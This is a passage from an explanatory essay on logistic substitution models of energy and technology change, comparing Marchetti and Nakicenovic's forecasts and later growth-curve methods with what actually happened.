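The log-odds plot makes the remaining errors look small. The 7-point error in gas's 22 percent share moves a dot by only 4 or 5 percent of the chart's height. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also plotted the ordinary shares, where the same error takes up 7 percent of the height, but they based most of their discussion on the log-odds plot.

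Modis later examined the same world chart with data to 2017 and found that coal and gas had begun to deviate from their lines as early as the mid-1960s, within the period the test covered. Advocates of the method had expected these deviations to disappear, as earlier ones had, but they grew, and the projections beyond 1975 went badly wrong. When the test was published, nobody could have told from the chart whether the latest deviations were noise or the start of a change.

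### Peterka's derivation from investment and cost

People who saw Marchetti's early charts told him to find an explanation before using them. He replied that a law either works or doesn't, and that tests are the only reason to accept one. V. Peterka thought that a forecast needed assumptions critics could examine, and tried in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) to derive the curves from the finances of competing industries.

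He started from the idea that an established industry pays for its own growth. Let P be its yearly production, p the market price, c the cost of producing one unit, and a the investment needed to raise yearly production by one unit. The money left after costs pays for new capacity, so

a × dP/dt = P(p − c)

and production grows at the rate (p − c)/a. If two industries sell at the same price and need the same investment per unit, the price cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other. Industry 1 then gains on industry 2 at the rate (c₂ − c₁)/a. For example, if new capacity costs $10 per unit of yearly output and one industry produces each unit 50 cents more cheaply, it gains on its rival by 5 percent a year.

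The ratio of any two market shares therefore changes at a constant rate as long as the cost difference lasts. With two competitors this gives exactly the logistic curve that Fisher and Pry had used. With more, each share is

fᵢ(t) = wᵢ(t) / (w₁(t) + w₂(t) + … + wₙ(t)), where wᵢ(t) = fᵢ(0) × e^(−cᵢt/a)

The shares always add up to 100 percent, so the formula doesn't have to calculate any share as a remainder or include a rule for when saturation ends. Shares are also smoother than production figures because a change in price or total demand affects all competitors alike and cancels out in the shares.

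Peterka regarded Marchetti's rule as a good approximation of this more general law. In the worked example, Peterka's formula reproduces B's share to within 5 points over the whole 60 years if it has the same shares in year 30 and the right ratio of A to C in years 0 and 60. But the two versions can still give different forecasts. In Peterka's fit to world data for 1920 to 1971, gas gains on oil by only 1.2 percent a year and would have caught up in about 2030. Devezas and colleagues report that Marchetti's lines gave gas a 52 percent share and oil 25 percent by the end of the twentieth century.

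Peterka also tested his formula on periods outside the data used to fit it. With constants estimated from 1945 to 1971, the curves matched the record going back 70 years after he combined wood and coal, which he had to do because no wood statistics existed after 1950. He had filled the gap with the model's own predictions, so only 6 of the 27 wood figures in his sample were real, and the fitting program treated the other 21 as very precise data. This has little effect on the results for oil and gas, because wood was by then a small part of the total, but the wood curve after 1950 is not evidence for the model. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also doubted the older wood figures, which looked too smooth to be real measurements. When they refitted the world data without wood, the other curves moved by no more than a few percent of the market.

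A larger gap in the derivation is that Peterka never calculated the past growth rates of coal, oil and gas from their costs. He estimated them from the shares, as Marchetti had, so the good fit does not show that cost differences caused the changes in share. He acknowledged that a direct check was hard. Some customers pay extra for the comfort of oil heating, and he subtracted this premium from oil's cost, but nobody had measured it. He also questioned what investment per unit could mean for firewood. When he let investment differ between fuels, his estimates of the differences varied widely from one period to another. He therefore assumed equal investment for all fuels, after showing that unequal investment changes the curve little between 10 and 90 percent of the market.

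Peterka did use costs for nuclear power, since there was almost no history to fit. Two West German assessments put the investment at 1,150 and 1,500 marks per kilowatt, which implied very different constants for the model. He was reassured that the resulting projections differed less than he had expected. But cost estimates that vary this much are a weak basis for a growth rate that has to hold for decades.

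F. Fleck, a doctoral student at Karlsruhe, offered another explanation, in which a technology spreads through many unconnected decisions, much as flu spreads through chance contacts. Peterka and Fleck (1978), in the theoretical volume of *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, conceded that Fleck's constants could be measured only after a technology had spread, so the theory could not help forecast that spread. They also said Peterka's version might be weak because it requires differences in profit to stay constant, on average, for very long periods. They suggested inferring from the regular curves that costs and prices must behave regularly too, but this would be circular if the curves were then used to support the theory.

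Peterka objected that the existing models were fatalistic. He thought governments could steer substitution through taxes and prices, because these change the cost differences. If he was right, the lines of the previous century were straight because relative costs had been fairly steady, and a lasting change in taxes, technology or fuel prices should bend them. Marchetti and Nakicenovic doubted that the price rises after 1973 were such a change, since similar ones in the past had not altered the rates of substitution, presumably because the prices of competing fuels soon adjusted to one another. They called this a hypothesis that deserved more study.

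## What the substitution model projected for energy, and what happened

Marchetti and Nakicenovic's curves projected that natural gas would supply about half of the world's energy in 2000, with oil falling to a quarter and coal to a tenth. Gas actually supplied less than a quarter that year, and oil and coal together supplied more than 60 percent. The projection for nuclear power was nearly right for 2000 and far too high after that. The expectation that solar power would remain negligible for 50 years held for almost 40 years.

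### What the charts projected

In 1975 Marchetti concluded from his charts that fusion and solar power could not take a sizable part of the market before 2050 and that a revival of coal was improbable, which left a choice to "go nuclear or bust". According to a caption, the charts illustrate the method and have no predictive value. Marchetti and Nakicenovic were bolder in 1979, although they called their projections exploratory. They listed as their most important predictions a fairly rapid phase-out of coal, a large role for gas over the next 50 years, and a negligible one for solar, geothermal and fusion energy. Because they called these predictions, it is fair to judge them as forecasts.

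Nuclear power had too short a history to fit a curve to, so they started from construction plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency listed enough plants to bring world capacity to 430 gigawatts by 1990. They estimated that this would supply 5 to 10 percent of the world's energy that year. Allowing for delays, they assumed a nuclear share of 6 percent in 2000, with 10 percent as a faster case. They also added a hypothetical source, either solar power or fusion, which starts at 1 percent in 2000 and then grows as fast as nuclear.

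The charts depended heavily on these additions. When Marchetti drew the American chart in 1975 without nuclear power or any other new source, gas ended up supplying all of the country's energy. He called this absurd and concluded that some new source had to arrive. The result was also a reason to doubt the gas projections, because the model assigns the newest large source whatever share the older ones lose, whether or not customers could use it.

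### Shares in 2000 and 2020

For a fair comparison, the actual shares in the table count energy as the 1979 study did, using BP's figures for fuels. The study's world data covered wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power but left out hydropower. It counted nuclear electricity as the heat needed to generate it at 33 percent efficiency. The number before each slash leaves out wood, and the one after includes it.

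Devezas and colleagues give the projected shares of oil, gas and coal at the end of the century. The approximate shares for 2020 come from extending the same lines with the model's rules, assuming that nuclear power had 6 percent in 2000. All figures are percentages.

| Source | Projected, 2000 | Actual, 2000 | Projected, 2020 | Actual, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25 | 42 / 37 | 12 | 33 / 32 |
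| Gas | 52 | 23 / 21 | 63 | 26 / 25 |
| Coal | 10 | 27 / 24 | 4 | 29 / 27 |
| Nuclear | 6 or 10 | 8 / 7 | 18 | 6 / 5 |
| Solar and other new sources | 1 | under 1 | 3 | 6 / 6 |
| Wood | 1 | – / 11 | under 1 | – / 5 |

The model's projection was furthest off for gas, by about 30 percentage points in 2000 and more than 35 in 2020. It projected that coal would be almost gone by 2020, but coal still supplied more than a quarter of the world's energy. Oil's share fell, as projected, but in 2020 it was still nearly three times the projected figure, even though the pandemic had cut oil use more than that of other fuels.

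The projection for nuclear power was the most accurate for 2000, partly by luck. Nuclear power grew much faster than the curve at first and already had 6 to 7 percent of the market by 1990. Then new orders nearly stopped and its share levelled off, so the curve reached the actual share around 2000 and then rose above it. World capacity has still not reached the 430 gigawatts that planners expected for 1990. The faster case, with a 10 percent share in 2000, gives nuclear power about 35 percent in 2020, six times its actual share.

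The unadjusted curve projected that nuclear power would supply more than 60 percent of American electricity in 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspected that such rapid early growth would slow, and a scenario with slower growth gave about 30 percent. The actual share was 20 percent.

The share of new sources in 2020 depends on how one counts electricity from wind and sunlight. If it is counted the way nuclear power is, new sources had 6 percent of the market, about twice the share projected for the hypothetical source. Counting the electricity itself gives about 3 percent. Most of that was wind, biomass and biofuels, which the hypothetical source did not include. The forecast was right about fusion, which still supplies nothing, and geothermal energy, which supplies well under 1 percent.

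Both the data and the forecast for wood were wrong. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's statistics showed a steep fall in the amount of wood burned between 1860 and 1950, but later reconstructions show little or no fall. According to Energy Skeptic's *Vaclav Smil on why there will be no energy transition*, nearly 3 billion people still rely on wood, charcoal, straw and dung, mainly for cooking, and these fuels supplied about 5 percent of the world's primary energy in 2020. Estimates of wood use vary, so the figures after the slashes could be off by a few points.

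### National forecasts

The model gave national markets shorter time constants than the world, so its national forecasts came due sooner.

| Place | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Oil virtually gone by 2000 | Oil at 38 percent in united Germany in 2000 |
| Netherlands | Coal gone in 1980, oil in 1990 | Coal about a tenth and oil more than a third in 2000 |
| Belgium | Oil gone in about 1990 | Oil about 40 percent in 2000 |
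| Western Europe | Oil and nuclear 10 percent each in 2000 | Oil nearly 40 percent, nuclear about 14 |
| Italy | Nuclear 10 percent in 2000 | No nuclear power after 1990 |
| France | Nuclear 8 percent in 1980 | About 8 percent in 1980, more than a third by 1990 |
| United States | Nuclear 10 percent in 2000 | 8 percent |

Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed that the oil forecasts were strange. They asked "what will automobiles run on?" if oil disappeared from West Germany by 2000, and suggested liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. They admitted that the Belgian result was hard to accept on technical grounds, but slower growth for gas would have delayed oil's disappearance there by only a few years, so they left the question open and kept the curves.

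The problem is that the model treats all energy as a single market, in which gas can replace oil in any use. Gas replaced heating oil in many German homes, but very few cars can run on it, and oil still supplies about 90 percent of the world's transport energy. The method did better where the competing technologies were interchangeable. The 1979 study also projected that longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face under movable roof supports, would dominate American underground coal mining within 20 years. They were producing about half of underground coal output by the early 2000s.

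Governments could greatly change how the nuclear forecasts turned out. France and Italy both depended heavily on imported oil in the 1970s. The French government ordered dozens of reactors, and nuclear power rose from 2 percent of the country's energy in 1972 to more than a third in 1990, faster than any substitution in the world data. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum. A forecaster could not have predicted either result from the two countries' past energy shares, so Peterka was right that policy can steer substitution.

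### When the shares left the curves

The shares of the four main energy sources diverged from their projected curves at different times. Gas was already below its curve when the 1979 study came out. The curve gives gas a 26 percent share in 1975, when its actual share was about 20 percent. By 1985 the curve had reached 36 percent, while the actual share was 21 percent.

Coal's share of world energy stopped falling in the mid-1970s. It was about 30 percent in 1975 and 31 percent in 1985, when the model had projected about 20 percent. China explains only the later part of the forecast's failure, though many accounts blame it for the whole. In 2000, before China's coal use expanded greatly, coal was already 14 to 17 percentage points above its projected share. From 2000 to 2013, China accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in world coal use, and coal's share rose from 27 percent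 to about 32 percent.

Oil's share stayed close to its projected curve for longer. It fell from nearly half in 1975 to about 42 percent in 1985 because power stations and factories switched away from fuel oil after the price rises. By then the easy switching was over, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. In 2000 oil's share was still about 42 percent, compared with the projected 25 percent.

Policy helped to hold gas back. The European Community restricted its use in new power stations in 1975, and the United States did the same in 1978, because officials thought gas too scarce to burn for electricity. Both repealed the restrictions between 1987 and 1991. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had guessed that the price rises of the 1970s would not change the rates of substitution. But utilities responded to those rises by ordering coal-fired and nuclear plants that run for 40 years or more, and the plants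 stayed in use after prices fell.

### Waiting for the old trend to return

The modelers could see the departures from the model during the 1980s, but they expected them to be temporary. In *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, a talk to a congress in Milan, Marchetti (1984) left the forecast unchanged. Gas would be "the fuel of our lifetime", nuclear power would slowly gain share, and the rest would decline. He ruled out a return of coal because no declining technology had recovered in any of the roughly 400 cases he had collected. He gave what he called soft energies essentially no chance for 50 years.

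One of his predictions in Milan came true quickly. He noticed that past spikes in energy prices had lasted about ten years, and concluded that oil prices would soon fall substantially. They roughly halved in 1986. That forecast came from a study of long waves in the economy, not from the substitution curves.

Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, acknowledged that American coal and gas had been off their long-term paths for ten years. Earlier departures, such as those of coal and oil in the 1940s and 1950s, had lasted more than two decades before the shares returned to trend, and he suggested that the same might happen again. This was consistent with the record, but it made the model very hard to refute, because if a 20-year departure is acceptable, a 20-year forecast cannot be shown to be wrong while people are still using it.

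His projection for the United States had gas dominating after the 1980s and oil still supplying about 30 percent of energy at the end of the century. He assumed that nuclear power would double its 4 percent share by 2000. Nuclear did reach 8 percent, but oil supplied 39 percent and gas only 24, barely more than coal.

The United States has since moved towards the old forecast. Gas supplied about 36 percent of American energy in 2024, close to oil's 38 percent, while coal had fallen to 8 percent. But gas lost ground for about a quarter of a century before it recovered, and it is still well short of the dominance the curves projected, so it is hard to call this a late return to trend. Gas recovered because fracturing made shale gas cheap, and the model did not account for new ways of producing an existing fuel.

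In the 1990s Nakicenovic still described the competition among energy sources as a regular process with fairly simple rules, while showing a chart on which the data had visibly departed from the model's lines. But a 1995 report that he wrote with Michael Jefferson for the institute and the World Energy Council set out six scenarios instead of one projection. In one of them, oil and gas run short and the world returns to coal, an outcome the 1979 study had practically ruled out.

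In 2008, Devezas and colleagues tried to restore the regular pattern by treating energy efficiency as another competitor. They divide each fuel's share by the factor by which the world's economic output per unit of energy has risen since 1960, and assign the difference to efficiency. If that factor is 1.5, a fuel that supplies 45 percent of energy is credited with 30 percent, and efficiency gets the other 15. The fossil fuels' adjusted shares then resume their decline, and efficiency rises like a new energy source.

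The adjustment reflects a real change, since the world did save a great deal of energy after 1973. But the adjusted share of fossil fuels has to fall whenever economic output grows faster than energy use, even if the mix of fuels never changes. The data up to 2020 also included a government projection in which the fuel shares stay almost constant and output per unit of energy rises by 2 percent a year. The logistic curves were therefore fitted to a decline that was partly assumed.

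Their extrapolation has already proved wrong for 2014, when it projected a mix of 20 percent coal, 50 percent oil and gas, and 30 percent nuclear and renewables, with fossil fuels adjusted for efficiency. The unadjusted shares that year were about 30, 56 and 14 percent. Adjusting them for the growth in output per unit of energy since 1960, a factor of roughly 1.6, raises the share of nuclear and renewables only to about 20 percent.

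Other modelers remained optimistic about nuclear power. In 1996 Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka fitted a logistic diffusion model to past world energy use. Even after making nuclear power less competitive than the model had suggested, they expected oil, gas and nuclear to each supply about 30 percent of the world's energy by 2050 (described in International Futures' *Energy Forecasts*). Nuclear's share has fallen since 1996.

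### Smil's criticism

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil rejected the idea that nothing could influence the system. In the passage that Devezas and colleagues quote, he argued that many forces began to reshape energy use after 1973 and replaced substitution with "largely stable energy shares". He named the revival of coal, the stagnation of nuclear power, the end of Japan's rapid growth, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. He thought logistic analysis might not suit long-term forecasting because it cannot account for such changes.

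The record supports Smil's description of the late twentieth century. Between 1985 and 2000, the shares of oil, coal, gas and nuclear power in world energy each changed by only a few points. Several of the forces he named were the kind of event the model was supposed to absorb. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had shown that shares recovered from wars and depressions, but those shocks had ended within a decade or so. Reactor orders never recovered in the West, and China's growth lasted for decades.

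World energy shares stayed stable while the energy mix changed within countries. Britain was giving up coal and France was building reactors, while China's growing economy ran mostly on coal. Fast growth in a country with an older energy mix can hide another country's completed substitution in the world shares. Coal's world share therefore depended on where growth would happen, which a curve fitted to past world shares cannot show.

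### Shares and absolute quantities

Historians also object more broadly to the idea that one fuel replaces another. In his 2024 book *More and More and More*, the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new energy sources have mostly been added to the old ones, and have often increased their use. Coal mines, for example, needed huge quantities of timber to hold up their roofs. On this view, a chart of shares makes this accumulation look like a series of transitions.

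The totals support his claim. Coal overtook wood as an energy source only in about 1900, according to Energy Skeptic. Over the next century wood's share fell from about half to about a tenth, but the amount burned roughly doubled. Coal's share fell slightly between 1975 and 2000, while the amount burned rose by more than 40 percent. In 2025 the world used more coal, more oil and more gas than in either 1975 or 2000.

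Marchetti noted in 1975 that phasing out a source does not necessarily mean producing less of it, so growing output from a source with a falling share doesn't refute the model's arithmetic. But a falling share for coal isn't necessarily good news for the climate, because carbon dioxide emissions depend on the tonnes of coal burned.

His own estimates of quantities did not show the accumulation either. The 1984 paper assumed that energy use would grow by 3 percent a year and calculated how much of each fuel the world would burn from 1975 to 2050, in billions of tonnes of coal equivalent (the energy in a tonne of good coal).

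| Source | Projected use, 1975–2050 | Actual use, 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 80 | about 200 |
| Oil | 210 | about 270 |
| Gas | 550 | about 160 |
| Nuclear | 750 | about 40 |

The world had burned the projected total of coal by about 2002, and it reached the projected total for oil in the late 2010s. To reach the total for gas, it would have to burn gas at about three times the present rate for the next 25 years. The forecast that coal would decline was therefore wrong in absolute terms as well as in shares, and the absolute error was larger.

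### The model against its rivals

In the model's defence, forecasting energy use was hard in the 1970s, and many people did it badly. Smil pointed out that many prominent forecasts of American energy use in 2000, published between 1960 and 1979, were at least 40 to 50 percent too high. Advocates of renewable energy did worse. The Danish physicist Bent Sørensen suggested in 1980 that renewables could supply 49 percent of American energy by 2005, but they supplied about 6 percent. Compared with such forecasts, Marchetti's scepticism about new energy sources was well founded.

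A closer rival forecast came from the same institute. Hafele (1980), in *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments*, reported two scenarios from a program he led there. His team divided the world into seven regions, assumed rates of population and economic growth, estimated how much energy each region would need, and used a computer to find the cheapest supply within limits on resources and construction. Hafele also included a logistic substitution chart for the United States and remarked on its regularity, but he did not use that method for the world projections.

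The table compares the forecasts for 2000, with the shares of the four main sources rescaled to total about 100 percent. For the substitution model, it uses the case with 10 percent nuclear power, which fits best with the other published shares. The last row assumes that the shares stayed the same after 1975, the base year of Hafele's scenarios. The total miss is the sum of the four errors in percentage points.

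| Forecast for 2000 | Oil | Coal | Gas | Nuclear | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 42 | 27 | 23 | 8 | – |
| Substitution model | 26 | 10 | 54 | 10 | 66 |
| Hafele, low scenario | 38 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Hafele, high scenario | 38 | 31 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| 1975 shares unchanged | 48 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The substitution model did far worse than Hafele's scenarios and far worse than assuming no change. Its one advantage was on nuclear power, where its projection was slightly closer to the outcome than Hafele's high scenario, though no better than his low one. The nuclear projection was a cautious estimate based on construction plans, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the curves.

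Hafele's success was limited, and his scenarios also went wrong over a longer period. They gave gas a steady share because he assumed that companies would not ship it between continents, but ships now carry a large part of the gas that countries trade. By 2024, solar panels had already exceeded the higher of his two scenarios for solar power in 2030.

His scenarios projected that reactors would supply 1.3 to 1.7 terawatt-years of heat in 2000 and 5.2 to 8.1 in 2030. (A terawatt-year is about 31.5 exajoules.) Reactors actually supplied about 0.9 in 2000 and supply little more now. His ranges for the other fuels in 2000 were more accurate. Oil supplied 4.9 terawatt-years (he projected 4.8 to 5.9) and gas 2.7 (he projected 2.5 to 3.1). Coal supplied 3.1, below his range of 3.9 to 4.9.

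Marchetti projected total energy use more accurately than Hafele. His 1975 world chart assumed that use would grow 2 percent a year, the long-run average, and so reach 1.8 times its 1970 level by 2000. Actual use reached about 1.9 times that level. Hafele's low scenario was about 8 percent too high for 2000, and his high scenario was about 35 percent too high. Marchetti's total came from an exponential trend, not a logistic curve, and in 1984 he switched to 3 percent growth, which made his later totals too high.

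The strongest part of the defence is that energy transitions take decades, and Smil agrees with Marchetti on this. According to Energy Skeptic's account of Smil's work, oil did not supply a quarter of all fossil energy until the late 1950s, nearly a century after commercial drilling began, and gas took about 130 years to reach the same share. But the model projected much faster change, with gas growing from 20 percent of the market to more than half in 25 years. Gas actually gained about three percentage points. Marchetti and Nakicenovic were right that new sources start slowly, but they greatly underestimated how long the old ones would last.

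Even the slow start may not hold for every new energy source. Resilience's *Watts Up, Vaclav?* disputed Smil's version of this claim on the grounds that electricity from wind grew by 27 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, and electricity from solar panels by 42 percent. Both still supplied very little energy then, so the growth rates proved little about their eventual shares. Solar panels alone now supply about 3 to 4 percent of the world's energy, counting their electricity as the 1979 study counted nuclear power, and that share has roughly doubled since 2020.

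## Tests of growth curves on new products and technologies

Marchetti and Nakicenovic took the logistic curve from research on how new seeds, machines and materials replace old ones. The evidence for the curve was stronger there than it ever became for energy. Growth curves fit completed adoptions very well, but they are much less reliable for forecasting adoptions still under way, because a ceiling estimated from early data is usually too low. A plain trend line has sometimes forecast better.

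### Hybrid corn and industrial machines

In the 1930s American seed companies began to sell hybrid corn, a cross between inbred lines that yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the varieties farmers already grew. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), a doctoral dissertation in economics at the University of Chicago, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Griliches set the ceiling of each curve by eye on logistic graph paper, much as Hubbert later did for oil discoveries, and then fitted a straight line to the data between 5 and 95 percent of that ceiling.

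The r² was at least 0.95 in 28 of the 31 states. Griliches advised treating these figures with caution, since the fits left out the extreme values and gave less weight to errors in the middle. The table shows how much the curves differed from state to state.

| State | Year hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling | Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling | Ceiling, percent of corn land |
|---|---|---|---|
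| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100 |
| New York | 1939 | 12 | 95 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 10 | 94 |
| Mississippi | 1945 | 12 | 60 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 9 | 80 |

He attributed the differences to profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies served the densest corn regions first, so good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s. Farmers then switched faster where yields were high, because a gain of 15 to 20 percent added more bushels there. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, reexamined the same data and gave more weight to government promotion and to the droughts of 1934 and 1936. The curve fits equally well under either explanation, so its fit cannot show which is right.

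Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, expected hybrid use in the South to level off at 70 to 80 percent, well above the ceilings he had fitted for Mississippi and Louisiana three years earlier. He wrote that a ceiling changes as hybrids improve and as the market for corn grows. By the time Dixon (1980) measured the spread again with later data, in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, nearly all American corn land was planted with hybrids. Griliches had used the curves to summarise and compare regions, and that comparison still holds, but as forecasts his ceilings for Mississippi and Louisiana were at least 40 percentage points too low.

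Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, traced how quickly large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railways adopted 12 innovations, such as the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. On average, nearly eight years passed before half the firms used an innovation, but the time ranged from less than one year to 15 years. Logistic curves fitted the data well. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, profitability and the size of the investment explained about nine tenths of the differences in how quickly innovations spread.

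In principle, a forecaster could use this result to estimate the speed of adoption before any firm has adopted. But Mansfield's equation also contained a separate constant for each industry, so it used six estimated numbers to explain twelve speeds. A firm may also take years to switch over after its first purchase. In a later study of 30 railways, Mansfield found that more than 70 percent took over eight years to replace steam with diesel completely.

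### The rule that a substitution runs to completion

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, assembled 17 cases in which one product or process was replacing another. The time the new product took to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market ranged from about 8 years for detergent in Japan to 58 years for synthetic rubber. When they rescaled time to allow for these differences, all 17 cases lay close to a single line on a log-odds plot.

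They also assumed that once a substitution has progressed a few percent, it will run to completion, reasoning that a product that can win that much of a market while it is still expensive and unfamiliar will only get more competitive. The 17 good fits support the logistic shape, but they are weaker evidence for this assumption because most of the substitutions were unfinished in 1971. The table compares four of the fitted lines for the United States with what happened later.

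| New and old product | Fitted year of equal shares | Fitted years from 10 to 90 percent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic oxygen and open-hearth steel | 1968 | 10.5 | Complete in 1991, about a decade late |
| Margarine and butter | 1957 | 56 | Margarine reached nearly three quarters in the mid-1970s; butter overtook it again in the mid-2000s |
| Synthetic and natural rubber | 1956 | 58 | Natural rubber regained share, and supplies nearly half of world use |
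| Plastic and metal in cars | 1981 | 16 | Plastic is about a tenth of a car's weight |

Plastic in cars is the fairest test of the rule, because the line put its share in 1970 at about 5 percent, the level at which the outcome was supposed to be settled. Plastic was projected to reach 90 percent by 1989. Carmakers adopted it for bumpers, dashboards and trim but kept metal for the body and engine, so the two materials competed for only part of the market, as oil and gas did in West Germany.

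Natural rubber and butter show that an old product can recover. Radial tyres need more natural rubber than the tyres they replaced, and they became standard just as synthetic rubber seemed to be displacing it. Butter gained from fears about the trans fats in margarine. Metcalfe points out that studies of a new technology tend to overlook improvements in its rivals. Historians call such improvements the sailing ship effect, because builders improved sailing ships once steamships threatened them.

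Substitutions can also finish sooner than the curve implies. Dattée (2017), in *Convex drops in technological substitutions*, found that in many cases sales of the old technology suddenly collapse instead of tailing off smoothly. A manufacturer that relies on the smooth curve will then greatly overestimate the old product's remaining sales.

The choice of cases also favours the rule. Statisticians seldom compile a long series for a product that stalls at 3 percent, so most cases in collections of substitutions got much further. Nuclear power is an exception, with good records even though it stalled after passing the few percent that the rule requires.

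### The Bass model and colour television

The logistic has no good account of how adoption starts, since growth in it depends entirely on existing users. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, added a source of buyers who do not depend on earlier ones. With N for the number of people who have bought the product and m for the number who ever will, the model is

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

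The first factor is the chance that a person who has not yet bought the product buys it this year, and the second is the number of such people. The first factor is the sum of a constant, p, for advertising and other outside influences, and an imitation term, qN/m, which grows as more people buy the product. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic with growth rate q. If q is zero, sales are highest at the launch and decline from then on.

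When q is larger than p, yearly sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, slightly before half of the eventual buyers have bought. *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) averaged 213 published sets of estimates and got about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which puts the peak about six years after launch. The timing is sensitive to both numbers. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* gives an example in which sales peak after 6 years with p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, but after 18 years with p at 0.005 and q at 0.2.

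Bass tested the model on historical sales of eleven durable goods and reported that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. He also forecast future sales of colour televisions. US sales had jumped from 2.7 million sets in 1965 to 4.7 million in 1966. According to *Time*, manufacturers expected to sell more than 7 million in 1967, and they later cut their estimate by a million. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected 6.5 to 7 million. Actual sales were about 5.6 million, so forecasts that extended the recent trend were much too high after only one year.

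Bass's curve predicted that sales of color television sets would peak in 1968 at between 6 and 7 million. Sales reached about 6.2 million that year, stayed level in 1969 and fell to about 5.3 million in 1970. The forecast looked very accurate in 1970, although the trade magazine Mart (1968) had also expected sales of 6 million for 1968. Sales then climbed to about 10 million in 1973.

Some of those later sales were replacements and second sets, which the Bass model does not try to predict, but first purchases also stayed high. About a quarter of American homes had a colour set in 1968, and Early Television gives 77.1 percent for 1977 and 83 percent for 1980. The share rose by almost 6 points a year for nine years after the forecast peak, compared with about 8 points in the best year. A Bass curve falls after its peak roughly as fast as it rose, which would have left few first-time buyers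 by 1973. Like Hubbert's US forecast, this one dated the first peak correctly but was far too low afterwards.

### The Gompertz curve

The Gompertz curve allows for a long second half. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised the formula in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age, and forecasters later adopted it for growth:

dQ/dt = bQ ln(K/Q)

K is again the ceiling, and b sets the speed. Growth is fastest when Q reaches K/e, or 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent for the logistic. The climb from 50 to 90 percent takes 57 percent longer than the climb from 10 to 50 percent, whereas on a logistic the two take the same time.

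The choice between the curves matters most at the turning point. If yearly sales of a product have just peaked and 10 million people own it, a logistic curve implies an eventual 20 million owners and a Gompertz curve implies 27 million. Metcalfe cites a review by the economist Paul Geroski which found that many adoption curves are closer to a Gompertz curve, with their fastest growth before the halfway point. This may happen because prices, quality or the size of the market change while the product spreads. A logistic process with a rising ceiling does not trace a logistic curve, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the cause.

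### Which curve forecasts best

Several researchers have tested growth curves by fitting them to the earlier part of a data series and comparing their forecasts with the later points. Young (1993), in *Technological growth curves*, did this for nine curves on several dozen historical series. Which curve forecast best depended on the kind of data, and Young recommended choosing a curve from the features of the series before fitting it.

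Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, ran a more uniform test, comparing 17 curves on the growth of telephone networks in 15 countries. Simple curves such as the logistic and the Gompertz generally forecast better than those with extra parameters. A version of the logistic that starts each forecast from the latest observation also did well, which makes sense because a curve fitted to the whole history can miss the current level.

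*Technological forecasting*, a 1998 paper, extended the comparison to 29 curves and used simulated data, for which the true curve was known. Identifying the right class of curve, defined by whether growth is fastest before, at or after the midpoint, was easier than identifying the best single curve. Averages of several curves' forecasts tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts.

Two later tests favoured more flexible curves. *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models for forecasting short product lifecycles* (Trappey and Wu, 2008) compared the three curves on data for 22 electronic products. The extended logistic, whose ceiling changes over time, did better than the other two for products with short lives. *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* (Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte, 2023)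 tested curves against held-back data on solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars in Swiss municipalities. Two generalised logistic curves and the Bertalanffy curve, first used for animal growth, were more accurate than the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves.

These tests can't be used to rank the curves because they use different error measures, products and horizons. More usefully, they agree that averaging helps. The Swiss study found that the middle of a range of simulated forecasts was more accurate than the single best-fitting curve, for every curve and all three technologies. It also recommended combining curves, with more weight on those that had performed better.

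Few of the comparisons include a method without an S-curve, but one on American spending on information systems does. Gurbaxani and Mendelson had reported in 1990 that S-curves adjusted for falling computer prices forecast this spending better than a linear trend. Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (1994), in *Principles for Examining Predictive Validity*, repeated the comparison with more forecasts, each made using only earlier data. The price adjustment helped, but simple trend extrapolation was more accurate than the adjusted S-curves. Trends can also fail badly, especially when growth is explosive, as the colour television forecasts for 1967 show. There is little evidence that an S-curve improves forecasts over a few years in a steadily growing market.

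Meade and Islam reviewed 25 years of this research in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (2006). They noted that the main models all existed by 1970 and that most later work made them more flexible, for example by adding prices and advertising, or by linking several countries or successive product generations. They judged that the research had settled few questions.

### Ceilings that follow the data

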